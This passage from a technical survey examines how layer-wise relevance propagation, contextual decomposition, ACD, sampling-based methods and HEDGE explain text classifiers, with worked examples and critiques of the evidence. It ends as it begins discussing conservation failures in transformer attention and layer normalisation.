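Arras and colleagues compared layer-wise relevance propagation with sensitivity analysis, which scores a word by the sum of its squared derivatives. They deleted words by setting their embeddings to zero and measured the network's accuracy after each deletion. They used the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words and computed all scores for the true class. On posts that the network had classified correctly, they deleted the highest-scoring words first, so accuracy should fall quickly if the scoring method is good. On misclassified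 posts they deleted the lowest-scoring words first, and accuracy should rise if those words caused the error.

| Posts | Order of deletion | LRP | Sensitivity analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | Highest scores first | Steepest fall in accuracy | Faster fall than random deletion, slower than LRP |
| Misclassified | Lowest scores first | Steepest rise in accuracy | Less effect than random deletion |

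Arras and colleagues published these results as curves without a table of values, so the ranking is clear but the margins are not. They averaged random deletion over ten runs, with a standard deviation below 0.0141.

The result on misclassified posts follows largely from the definitions, because squared derivatives are never negative and so cannot identify the words that count against the true class. The test also requires the correct label, which someone classifying new text would not have.

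A more serious limitation is that the experiment compared LRP with squared derivatives rather than with gradient × input. This network contains only ReLU units, max-pooling and linear layers, and the gradient, like LRP, passes through max-pooling only to the largest response. The LRP scores were therefore gradient × input scores, apart from small terms for biases and stabilisers. The experiment is good evidence that multiplying by the input and keeping the sign improves on squared derivatives, but not that LRP adds anything further. The deletion method may also have favoured LRP, because setting an embedding to zero matches the implicit zero reference that *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* identifies in both LRP and gradient × input.

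Arras and colleagues also used the scores to summarise whole posts. They weighted each word's embedding by its relevance, added the results into one vector per post and plotted the vectors in two dimensions. When they weighted each embedding dimension separately, LRP produced clear clusters by topic, and sensitivity analysis produced less distinct ones. However, they computed the relevances for the predicted class, so the weights already contained information about the classifier's prediction, which probably explains some of the separation. A longer follow-up, *What is relevant in a text document?*, notes that LRP also works for support vector machines that classify texts by their word counts.

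### A rule for gates

The basic rule divides relevance among the terms of a sum. An LSTM also multiplies numbers, and a product has no terms to compare. At each word *t*, the network updates its memory $c_t$ and its output state $h_t$ as follows, where ⊙ means multiplication element by element:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ have values between 0 and 1. They control how much old memory to keep, how much of the new content $g_t$ to add, and how much of the memory to pass on.

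*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, by four of the five researchers behind the newsgroup experiment, proposes a rule for these products. If $z_j = z_g \cdot z_s$, where $z_g$ is the gate and $z_s$ is the signal it controls, then

$$R_g = 0, \qquad R_s = R_j$$

The signal receives all the relevance and the gate receives none, but the gate still affects the explanation because it scales the product. Suppose the signal is 4 and the gate is 0.25, so the product is 1, and the next neuron adds 3 from its other inputs. If that neuron's relevance equals its value of 4, the signal receives 1. With the gate fully open, the product would be 4, the next neuron's value would be 7, and the signal would receive 4.

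In the backward pass through the LSTM, all the relevance of $h_t$ passes through the output gate and the tanh function to $c_t$. There it splits between the old memory, $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$, and the new content, $i_t \odot g_t$, in proportion to their values. The new content's share then passes through ordinary weighted sums to the current word's embedding and the previous output state.

Gradient × input assigns the full product of a gate and a signal to each factor, because the derivative with respect to either one is the other. The total is therefore twice the product. LRP avoids this doubling by treating the gate as a fixed weight, so the signal receives all the relevance. In their 2025 paper, Arras and colleagues call this the signal-take-all rule and contrast it with a uniform rule, which also conserves the total but gives half the relevance to each factor.

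The signal-take-all rule ignores a word's effect on the gates, although a word can change the prediction by opening or closing one. Suppose *but* closes the gate that preserves the memory of earlier praise. The relevance of the praise will then be small, as it should be, while *but* will receive no credit for reducing it.

### The sentiment network

The researchers tested the rule on the bidirectional LSTM that Li and colleagues had trained for their saliency experiment and made public. On the 2,210 test sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the network reached 46.3% accuracy with five classes and 82.9% with two. The researchers again compared LRP with squared derivatives. In their published examples, the target class was always the true class.

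With "very negative" as the target class, sensitivity analysis gave fairly high scores to *thrilling*, *master* and *must-see*. LRP gave positive relevance to words such as *waste*, *horrible* and *disaster*, and negative relevance to *funny*, *suspenseful* and *romantic*. LRP also helped to explain errors. For example, the network classified a very negative sentence about crossing a film off a "must-see list" as very positive, and LRP showed *must-see list* as strong evidence against the true class.

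The relevance of a negation depended on what it negated. With the same target, *not* and *n't* had negative relevance before *waste* and *horrible*, and positive relevance before *funny*, *good* and *worth*. A fixed list of positive and negative words could not reproduce this pattern, which suggests that the network had learned something about how negation works. However, it misclassified the negated phrase "it never fails to engage us", and LRP assigned strongly negative relevance to *fails* when the target was "very positive".

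The researchers also ranked the words in all the test sentences by their relevance to "very positive". The top LRP scores included *funnier*, *charm*, *gorgeous* and *excellent*, along with the less obvious *screen* and *wall*. The top scores from sensitivity analysis included *broken-down*, *lackadaisical* and *mournfully*. The LRP list is clearly more plausible, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction that does not make it more faithful, because a network might really have relied on a less obvious word such as *wall*.

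The deletion test is better evidence on that point. It involved deleting up to five words from each of the 1,849 sentences with at least ten words. Deleting words by their LRP scores changed accuracy the most, both on sentences the network had classified correctly and on those it had misclassified. On the misclassified sentences, sensitivity analysis again did worse than random deletion. These results, too, appeared only as curves.

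The test included two versions of LRP, both with an ε of 0.001. One divided the bias among the inputs so that total relevance was exactly conserved, and the other let the bias absorb its share. The second was slightly better at identifying influential words, although exact conservation makes the scores easier to interpret as parts of a whole.

In the 1,104 sentences with at least 19 words, most of the relevance fell in the second half, except when the target was "neutral". The researchers suggest that reviewers tend to describe a film first and judge it later. This is plausible, but the network could also be biased towards late words regardless of their content.

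LRP and gradient × input can produce quite different scores on an LSTM because it contains gates and tanh functions, so comparing them would have been informative. The 2017 experiments did not compare them, and the researchers added gradient × input to their comparisons only in 2019. Their published examples also did not include Li and colleagues' sentence about the interesting plot, although the researchers had the same bidirectional network.

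In 2017, Ding, Liu and colleagues also applied LRP to machine translation, in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*. Their network was recurrent and translated one word at a time. They computed how much each context word contributed to any chosen hidden state, and used the results to analyse translation errors.

### How much freedom the rules leave

The most common theoretical objection to LRP is that its rules are partly arbitrary. Besides the basic rule and the ε-rule, Bach and colleagues propose an αβ-rule, which handles positive and negative terms separately:

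$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} + \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\right), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

Here $z_{ij}^+$ and $z_{ij}^-$ are the positive and negative parts of a term, and $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are their sums. Positive and negative terms can no longer cancel in the denominator, so this rule needs no stabiliser for that purpose. The weights α and β are up to the user. For a neuron with terms of 3 and −1, no bias and a relevance of 2, the results are:

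| Rule | Input with term 3 | Input with term −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 3 | −1 |
| αβ-rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = −1 | 4 | −2 |
| αβ-rule, α = β = ½ | 1 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 2, so conservation can't be used to choose between them. Researchers choose by experience instead. Arras and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the ε-rule works well on language, while other rules suit the convolutional layers of image networks better. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* describes combining different rules in different layers of the same network.

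Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, replied to this objection. All five authors had also worked on the original method, and they describe its choice of rules as "mainly heuristic". Their alternative derives the rule for each neuron from a Taylor approximation. It treats the relevance of neuron *j* as a function of the inputs to that neuron and looks for a root point $\tilde{x}^{(j)}$, an input at which the function is zero. The relevance of input *i* is then

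$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\partial R_j}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{\tilde{x}^{(j)}}\big(x_i - \tilde{x}_i^{(j)}\big)$$

The root point acts as a neutral reference for the neuron, and the choice of root determines the rule. In the worked example, the relevance of $h_1$ is $2\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$, and its derivative with respect to each input is 2 when the unit is active. If inputs can be any real number, the nearest root to (1, 2) is (−0.5, 0.5). Each input differs from its root value by 1.5, so each gets a relevance of 2 × 1.5 = 3. If inputs cannot be negative, the method sets the positively weighted inputs to zero, which gives a root of (0, 0) and relevances of 2 and 4.

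Montavon and colleagues generalise the first case to the $w^2$-rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, and the second to the $z^+$-rule, which is the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0. They derive a third rule for inputs with upper and lower limits, such as pixels. In the one-layer network they analyse, all three rules conserve relevance and never make it negative if no bias is positive.

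This makes the choice of rule depend on the possible inputs instead of leaving it free, but it fits the text experiments poorly. Embeddings contain positive and negative numbers, so the argument would lead to the $w^2$-rule in the first layer. That rule ignores the size of the inputs, and the text experiments used versions of the ε-rule throughout. The main advantage of these versions over squared derivatives was negative relevance, which Montavon and colleagues exclude by assuming that no part of the input contradicts the presence of the object.

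The derivation also becomes approximate in deeper networks, where the relevance of a hidden neuron depends on the layers above in a complicated way. Montavon and colleagues either train an extra model to predict that relevance or treat part of the formula as constant. They tested the results on handwritten digits and photographs, but not on text.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that the theory does not remove the arbitrariness. A ReLU network is linear within each of a set of regions, and they prove that the Taylor approximation is valid only if the root lies in the same region as the input. The version that needs no extra training does not enforce this. In a small network, they found that many inputs had roots outside the valid region. They also prove that if the roots stay constant when the input changes slightly, the method reduces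 to a form of gradient × input. If the roots may vary with the input, a suitable choice of roots can justify any explanation.

They also cite earlier work by Sixt and others, who randomised the last layer of a network and found that some LRP explanations stayed the same. This happens with rules that pass relevance back through matrices with no negative entries, such as the $z^+$-rule, because the product of many such matrices soon loses almost all information about the layers above. The basic rule is not of this kind, and in a ReLU network it is equivalent to gradient × input, so it depends on the weights of every layer. For the newsgroup classifier, that equivalence justifies the rule better than deep Taylor decomposition does, but it also means the explanation has the limits of a first-order estimate. The gate rule in the sentiment network has no comparable derivation, and its support comes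 from the deletion tests and the intuition about gates.

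## Agglomerative contextual decomposition on a sentiment network

Gradient saliency and LRP score single words. Adding up the scores of the words in a phrase leaves out how the network combines them. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) gives the example of "used to be my favorite", from a Yelp review. The phrase is negative, although *favorite* is generally a strongly positive word. Gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and an earlier decomposition method all scored *favorite* as neutral or highly negative.

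Those scores are not necessarily wrong. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* that deleting *interesting* from "not interesting" makes a sentence less negative, so occlusion gives the word a negative score. But a network that has learned that *not* reverses the meaning of a positive word could get the same word scores as one that treats *interesting* as negative. Telling the two networks apart requires separate scores for *not*, for *interesting* and for the two words together.

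Contextual decomposition (CD), which Murdoch and colleagues introduced for LSTMs, scores any phrase. *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) introduced agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which uses these scores to decide which phrases to show.

### Splitting an LSTM into β and γ

The user chooses a phrase, and CD runs the LSTM over the whole text while splitting its memory $c_t$ and its output state $h_t$ into two parts at every word:

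$$c_t = \beta_t^c + \gamma_t^c, \qquad h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

The β part comes from the phrase alone. The γ part contains everything that involves a word outside the phrase, including interactions between the phrase and its context. After the last word, *T*, the network multiplies its state by a weight matrix *W* to obtain the class scores. The class scores are therefore the sum of $W\beta_T$ and $W\gamma_T$, and $W\beta_T$ is the CD score of the phrase.

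Sums are easy to split, but an LSTM also applies tanh and sigmoid functions. For a sum inside one of these functions, CD adds the terms one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each term makes. With two terms, the share of $y_1$ is

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

If both terms are 3, each gets about 0.5, half of the output. Gradient × input would give almost nothing to either because the unit is saturated.

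The gates multiply numbers, and CD expands each product into its terms. Suppose the phrase contributes 0.3 to a gate and the other words contribute 0.2, while the phrase contributes 2 to the new content and the other words contribute 1. The product is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The phrase alone produces 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 of this, so CD assigns 0.6 to β and the remaining 0.9 to γ. The mixed terms account for 0.7 of that 0.9.

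Products of a phrase term and a bias count towards β, while the product of two biases counts towards γ. Murdoch and colleagues left the output gate undecomposed because decomposing it did not improve the results.

CD captures interactions through these mixed terms. When *but* closes the gate that preserves the memory of earlier praise, LRP gives *but* no credit for doing so. CD multiplies the effect of *but* on the gate by the remembered praise. If the chosen phrase contains both *but* and the praise, the product goes to β and changes the phrase's score. If the phrase contains only one of them, the product goes to γ.

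### Tests of the phrase scores

Murdoch and colleagues trained one LSTM on the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where it reached 87.2% accuracy, and another on Yelp reviews, where its error rate was 4.6%. They first compared single-word scores with the coefficients of a logistic regression, a linear model that gives each word a fixed weight. On the Treebank, the correlation was 0.76 for CD, 0.72 for integrated gradients and at most 0.51 for the other methods. On Yelp, it was 0.56 for the earlier decomposition method and 0.52 for CD.

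A high correlation means that a method recovers a word's usual sentiment. It does not show that the LSTM used the word that way in a particular sentence, which is what a local explanation should describe.

The tests on phrases are more relevant. Murdoch and colleagues searched the Treebank for reviews in which a phrase of opposite sentiment takes up between a third and two thirds of the text. One such review begins by praising an actress and goes on to complain about her choices. If a method can detect the disagreement, positive phrases of this kind should score higher than negative ones. They measured the separation with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which ranges from 0 for no separation to 1 for complete separation:

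| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| CD | 0.74 |
| Gradient × input | 0.61 |
| Occlusion | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 |
| Earlier decomposition method | 0 |

Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases. The set-up may partly explain this result, since the baseline was a row of full stops instead of the zero vector, and Murdoch and colleagues rescaled the scores for each review.

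They also measured how the LSTM handled negation. The interaction score of a negated phrase is its own CD score minus the scores of its parts:

$$\mathrm{CD}(\textit{not good}) - \mathrm{CD}(\textit{not}) - \mathrm{CD}(\textit{good})$$

A method that adds up word scores always gives an interaction score of zero. CD clearly separated the interaction scores for phrases such as "isn't a bad film" from those for phrases such as "isn't very interesting". Occlusion, the only other method in the comparison that could produce interaction scores, left a noticeable overlap around zero. This is good evidence that CD detects an operation the network had learned, since the result does not depend on the words' own scores.

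### General rules for other networks

Singh and colleagues extended CD to networks with convolutional, fully connected, ReLU and max-pooling layers. Extending the LSTM rules directly worked badly on deep image classifiers, so they changed how CD handles biases and ReLUs.

In a linear layer with weights *W* and bias *b*, the two parts pass through the weights separately and share the bias in proportion to their absolute size:

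$$\beta' = W\beta + \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\,b, \qquad \gamma' = W\gamma + \frac{|W\gamma|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\,b$$

If the phrase contributes 3, the rest of the text contributes −1 and the bias is 2, the phrase receives three quarters of the bias. Its part becomes 4.5, and the other part becomes −0.5. These add up to 4, the layer's output.

For a ReLU, the phrase receives what the unit would output if β were its only input, and γ receives the remainder:

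$$\beta' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta), \qquad \gamma' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta + \gamma) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta)$$

At a max-pooling layer, CD selects the position with the largest value on the full input and passes on that position's β and γ. For the earlier classifier that takes the largest word value, CD therefore has the same weakness as integrated gradients, giving *superb* the entire 3.0 and *moving* zero. Scoring the two words as a pair does not help, because the pair also gets 3.0.

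When the phrase is the whole text, γ is zero at every layer under these rules, and the CD score equals the class score. The code published by Singh, Murdoch and Yu often works without changes on networks made of common layers, but custom layers may need an extra function.

In a network with only linear layers and ReLUs, and no biases, the rules put β through the same calculation as an input in which every word outside the phrase has an embedding of zero. The CD score is therefore the network's output on that input. Biases and max-pooling make the score differ from this output, because the context affects how CD treats them. In an LSTM, the rules for gates add to the difference.

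### A word that another word cancels

Suppose a hidden unit responds to *good* unless *not* suppresses it:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(\textit{good} - 3 \cdot \textit{not})$$

With *good* = 2 and *not* = 1, the sum is −1 and the output is 0. CD gives the following results:

| Phrase | β before ReLU | γ before ReLU | CD score | γ after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| not | −3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
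| not good | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Good* scores 2 alone, but the pair scores 0, which shows the cancellation. The interaction is 0 − 2 − 0 = −2. Gradient saliency and LRP give both words zero because the ReLU is inactive. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives both words zero because the unit is inactive along the whole path.

Occlusion gives *not* a score of −2, because removing it raises the output from 0 to 2, and gives *good* a score of 0. CD gives *not* alone a score of 0, so its scores reveal the cancellation only when *good* is compared with the pair.

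The older averaging rule would give *good* a score of 1 and *not* a score of −1. These scores reflect the opposition between the words well, but they add up to the pair's score of 0, so the interaction is zero. In a two-word text, averaging over orders always divides an activation function's output completely between the words, so the original method can find interactions only in the products of gates, whereas the newer rule also finds them in ReLUs.

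### How ACD chooses phrases

A sentence of 20 words contains 210 different runs of adjacent words, too many to show to a reader. ACD builds a small hierarchy of them, starting with single words:

1. Compute the CD score of each word and put the words in a queue, with the highest scores first.
2. Take out every group within *k*% of the highest score in the queue and add it to the hierarchy. Singh and colleagues set *k* to 90 for text.
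3. Extend each of these groups by one adjacent word, on either side, to create candidates.
4. Add the candidates to the queue, ranked by the score of the candidate minus the score of the original group.
5. Repeat from step 2 and stop once the algorithm has selected every word.

For example, take the invented phrase "truly great fun", with CD scores of 0.1 for *truly*, 2.0 for *great* and 0.5 for *fun*. Let "truly great" score 2.6, "great fun" 3.5 and the whole phrase 4.4. If only the top group is close enough to the maximum each time, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

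| Round | Group selected | Rank value | New candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | great | 2.0 | truly great (0.6), great fun (1.5) |
| 2 | great fun | 1.5 | truly great fun (0.9) |
| 3 | truly great fun | 0.9 | none |

The hierarchy contains "great", "great fun" and the full phrase, each with its CD score. "Truly great" does not appear, because the algorithm had selected all the words before reaching it.

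Singh and colleagues call the ranking value an interaction score, but it also includes the added word's own contribution. "Great fun" has a value of 1.5, of which 0.5 is the score of *fun*. The interaction is 1.0 by the formula that Murdoch and colleagues used for negation. A strongly positive word could therefore enter a group early without interacting with it.

The procedure can use any method of scoring groups, not just CD. On text, it groups only adjacent words, so it cannot pair *not* with *funny* in "not, despite the trailer, funny" without including the words in between.

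### The evidence from film reviews

Singh and colleagues applied ACD to an LSTM with about 86% accuracy on the two-class Treebank and used it to diagnose why the network classified a negative sentence as positive. In the hierarchy, two long phrases had the right signs. The praise for "a great ensemble cast" was positive, and the complaint that these actors could not make the film special was negative. The score became positive when the phrases merged. Singh and colleagues suggest that the network had wrongly learned a positive interaction between the two.

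The signs of the scores alone do not establish an interaction between the phrases. If the first phrase scored 3 and the second −2, simple addition would make the sentence positive. Finding an interaction would require comparing the score of the whole sentence with the sum of the scores of its parts. The hierarchy still narrows down the error, because it shows that the network scored the complaint as negative but that the complaint did not outweigh the praise.

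They also ran ACD on every sentence in the validation set and averaged each phrase's score over its appearances in the hierarchies. The highest and lowest averages included these:

| Length | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pleasurable, glorious | grotesque, sleep |
| 3 | great fun . | bleak and desperate |
| 5 | a pretty amazing accomplishment . | ultimately a pointless endeavor . |
| 8 | presents it with an unforgettable visual panache . | my reaction in a word : disappointment . |

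The lengths count punctuation marks as words. All the phrases have the expected sentiment, which makes the scores plausible. This agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are faithful to the network, because running an accurate sentiment classifier on each phrase alone would probably produce a similar list. Most of the longer phrases presumably occur only once, so each of their averages comes from a single sentence.

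A separate test of the hierarchy under adversarial changes used images of handwritten digits, not text.

### The study with eleven graduate students

Singh and colleagues asked eleven graduate students at their own institution, all of whom had taken a machine learning class, to compare ACD with CD, integrated gradients and occlusion. The two-part survey covered film reviews, handwritten digits and photographs.

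In the first part, the students tried to pick the more accurate of two models from explanations of their predictions. The weaker sentiment model was a copy of the stronger one with 25% of its weights randomly permuted, which lowered its accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. Each question showed one sentence that only the stronger model had classified correctly and one that only the weaker model had, so the students couldn't just choose the model that got the example right. They answered three questions for each combination of method and dataset, 36 in all, and every method used the same examples.

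In the second part, they ranked the four kinds of explanation by how much each led them to trust the model. They did this for three examples from each dataset, all of them correct predictions by the stronger model. The differences between ACD and the other methods were as follows:

| Dataset | Choosing the better model | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Significant over integrated gradients and occlusion, not over CD | Significant over all three |
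| Digits | ACD similar to the others | Significant over occlusion only |
| Photographs | Not significant (p between 0.07 and 0.15) | Significant over all three |

On film reviews, only ACD and CD did better than guessing. Both methods use CD scores, so comparing them isolates the effect of the hierarchy. The study therefore supports scoring with CD but does not show that the hierarchy helps people identify a better sentiment model. With eleven students and three questions each, it might have missed a moderate benefit.

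The trust result is statistically clearer but is weaker evidence of the explanations' quality. Students read in the survey that these examples came only from the good model, and all the predictions were correct, so there was no reason to distrust them. An explanation that made people trust wrong predictions could have scored just as well. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this part measured plausibility rather than faithfulness.

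### Making phrase scores independent of context

Although β is supposed to come from the phrase alone, the surrounding text can change it. Jin and colleagues show this for both versions of CD. The averaging rule includes the difference $\tanh(\beta + \gamma) - \tanh(\gamma)$, which depends on γ. In ACD, the context affects how much of the bias the phrase receives. In the bias example above, the phrase's part was 4.5 when the other words contributed −1. If they contribute −5, the phrase gets only three eighths of the bias and its part falls to 3.75. The context also affects which position max-pooling selects.

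For Jin and colleagues this undermines the measurement of interactions. To find out what two phrases gain by combining, one needs the importance of each without the influence of the other. They therefore define the importance of a phrase by averaging over many possible contexts. Their simpler algorithm, Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), has three steps:

1. Use a language model to replace the words around the phrase with other likely words.
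2. For each replacement, measure how much the class score falls when padding takes the place of the phrase.
3. Average the falls.

In symbols, if $\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_K$ are the versions of the text with new neighbouring words, *s* is the class score and *p* is the phrase,

$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[s(\hat{x}_k) - s(\hat{x}_k \text{ with } p \text{ padded})\Big]$$

To score *very* in "The film is very interesting", for example, the method samples new words on both sides of *very* and averages its effect across the resulting sentences. The main experiments replaced ten neighbouring words and used 20 samples. A companion method, Sampling and Contextual Decomposition (SCD), applies the same averaging at each activation function inside CD.

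Jin and colleagues compared the methods on an LSTM trained on the Treebank. They correlated word scores with the weights of a linear model, as Murdoch and colleagues had done, and phrase scores with the human sentiment labels:

| Method | Words | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Phrase alone as input | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| CD | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| ACD | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| SCD | 0.72 | 0.57 |
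| SOC | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The very low figures for ACD are surprising, because Singh and colleagues found that their changes to CD had little effect on small networks. The implementation may explain the difference. Singh and colleagues give the new activation rule for ReLUs, but Jin and colleagues describe it as applying to activation functions in general. If Jin and colleagues used it for the sigmoids in an LSTM, the rule would still credit a phrase whose β is zero with a gate activation of 0.5, the sigmoid of zero.

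Both comparisons also favour scores that ignore context. A linear model gives each word the same weight everywhere, and the human labels describe phrases, not their role in a particular prediction. A method that accurately captured an unusual use of a word would therefore do worse on both.

Running the network on the phrase alone did almost as well as SOC on phrases, with far less computation. To show the risk of this method, Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM on isolated words with reversed labels, in addition to the normal examples. Its accuracy on full sentences was unchanged, but the correlations for the phrase-alone method fell to −0.38 for words and 0.09 for phrases, while SOC and SCD stayed above 0.60 and 0.55. A network's response to a fragment can therefore be a poor guide to how it uses the same words in a sentence. Jin and colleagues did not report CD or ACD results for this test.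 ACD's scores would have the same weakness in a ReLU network without biases or max-pooling, where they equal the phrase-alone scores.

They also asked people to rank explanations by how much they increased trust. For BERT, a transformer, on film reviews, SOC ranked significantly above ACD. For an LSTM that identifies relations between people and organisations, SCD ranked significantly above CD. In that task they combined SCD with ACD's clustering procedure and extracted rules, such as that "a sister" followed by a person's name is evidence that two people are siblings.

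Jin and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of context independence. It makes the explanation of a phrase global, because the score describes the phrase's average effect across many sentences. For "used to be my favorite", a high score for *favorite* and a low score for the whole phrase show how the meaning reverses. But if *favorite* has an unusual role in one review, averaging over other contexts will tend to hide that role, even though it may be the reason for the prediction.

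### Splitting the sentence from the top down

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) builds the hierarchy in the opposite direction. Its method, HEDGE, starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits one of the current spans where the interaction between the two sides is weakest. HEDGE needs only the model's output, whereas CD needs a rule for each type of layer.

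To measure the interaction between adjacent spans *a* and *b*, HEDGE runs the model with different spans replaced by padding. If *S* is a set of other spans that stay in place and *f* is the probability of the predicted class, it computes

$$\Delta(a, b, S) = f(S \cup \{a, b\}) - f(S \cup \{a\}) - f(S \cup \{b\}) + f(S)$$

HEDGE then takes a weighted average over the possible sets *S*, known as the Shapley interaction index. It includes only nearby spans in these sets to keep the number of runs manageable. Suppose the model predicts "negative" and gives that class a probability of 0.9 with *not* and *good* both present, 0.6 with only *not*, 0.1 with only *good* and 0.5 with neither. The interaction is 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.7, so HEDGE would keep the words together until late in the process.

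As published, HEDGE splits text where the interaction is lowest, not where it is closest to zero. If the same two words occurred in a text that the model classified as positive, and the probabilities of "positive" were the complements of those above, their interaction would be −0.7. HEDGE would split them early, although they interact just as strongly.

HEDGE scores a span by giving the model only that span and subtracting the highest probability of any other class from the probability of the predicted class. It therefore relies on the network's response to fragments, and the experiment with reversed labels showed that this response can mislead. HEDGE still worked fairly well on short reviews. For an LSTM on the Treebank, deleting the top fifth of the words by HEDGE score lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.458 on average, compared with 0.441 for occlusion and 0.384 for CD.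 Occlusion could do better than HEDGE when only a few words were deleted.

To compare HEDGE with ACD, Chen and colleagues introduced a cohesion score. They moved the words of the most important phrase to random positions in the sentence and measured how much the probability fell, averaging over 100 shuffles. If the words work together, their order should matter. With an LSTM, HEDGE scored 0.020 on the Treebank and 0.050 on longer IMDB film reviews, against 0.015 and 0.038 for ACD. The differences are about one percentage point of probability or less. The score may also favour methods that choose longer phrases, because each shuffle then moves more words.

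One example is a negative review containing "bravura exercise in emptiness", which the LSTM classified as positive. HEDGE scored *bravura* as positive and *emptiness* as negative, and showed that "bravura exercise" turned "in emptiness" positive. ACD reversed the signs of the two words and missed the interaction. Saha and colleagues cite another case, in which HEDGE attributes the misclassification of a positive review to the LSTM's failure to combine *never* and *fails*, while ACD does not reveal the problem. In both cases, HEDGE's explanation makes more sense to a reader. But the LSTM misclassified both reviews, so it might also have been wrong about the individual words, and an explanation with odd signs could be the faithful one.

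Nine crowd workers also guessed the LSTM's predictions on 100 IMDB reviews. They saw each review with the highest-scoring word or phrase, cut to at most five words. Their guesses matched the prediction 89% of the time with HEDGE, 82% with occlusion and 68% with ACD. Since the LSTM was 87% accurate, someone who ignored the explanations and judged every review correctly would have matched about 87% of its predictions. HEDGE's 89% is therefore weak evidence that its explanations helped, though ACD's lower figure suggests its phrases confused or misled people.

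HEDGE and ACD differ in both their scores and their direction, so these comparisons cannot show that working from the top down is better. Chen and colleagues also tried a bottom-up version of HEDGE that uses the same scores. On "a waste of good performance", it did not combine *waste* and *good* until the last step, while the top-down version found "waste of good" earlier. They explain that a text divided into single words has more parts to consider, which makes the interaction scores less accurate, and that early mistakes carry over into every later merger. The explanation is reasonable, but they illustrate it with only this phrase.

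HEDGE works from the top down but still groups only adjacent words. *PE* (2024), which proposes a faster way to build text hierarchies, criticises it for neglecting interactions between non-adjacent words. A later greedy method, HE, lifts this restriction but is slow. According to *PE*, both methods ignore syntax and meaning when they group words.

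## The methods in transformers and large language models

The networks in the preceding experiments mostly apply weights that stay the same for every text. A transformer computes many of its weights from the text itself. For each position *j*, an attention head compares the vector at that position, $x'_j$, with every vector $x_i$ in the text. A softmax turns the comparison scores into attention weights, and the head outputs a weighted mixture:

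$$q_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_K W_Q^\top x'_j}{\sqrt{d_K}}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{q_{kj}}}, \qquad y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\,x_i$$

The learned matrices $W_K$ and $W_Q$ turn $x_i$ into a "key" and $x'_j$ into a "query", each with $d_K$ numbers. A transformer layer runs several heads in parallel and then passes each position through a small fully connected network, the MLP. Residual connections add each block's input to its output, and layer normalisation rescales the vectors to control their size.

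Gradient saliency needs no new rule for any of this, because standard software can differentiate every step. LRP and CD do need new rules.

### Where conservation breaks down

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) examined gradient × input, which matches the basic LRP rule in a ReLU network, and found that attention heads and layer normalisation both break conservation.

For example, an attention head might read two words with contents 2 and 1 and comparison scores 1.39 and 0. The attention weights are then 0.8 and 0.2, so the output is 1.8. If this output is also the class score, gradient × input assigns 1.6 and 0.2 to the words' contents, which add up to the whole score. But the output also depends on the comparison scores, so the method assigns another 0.22 to the first word's key and 0.22 to the query, bringing the total to 2.24.

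Ali and colleagues derive the general form, which they state for centred inputs:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j}, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

The last term is the surplus, which depends on the covariance between the comparison scores and the contents of the words. It appears twice because keys and queries each receive it. It can be positive or negative, so some heads count for too much in the explanation and others for too little.

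The softmax also causes a problem for any rule that divides an output among its inputs. If both scores in the example were zero, the attention weights would be 0.5 each and the head would still output 1.5, so most of the output in the example does not come from the scores.

Layer normalisation does more damage. It subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by the standard deviation, with a small constant ε to prevent division by zero. Ali and colleagues prove that

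$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

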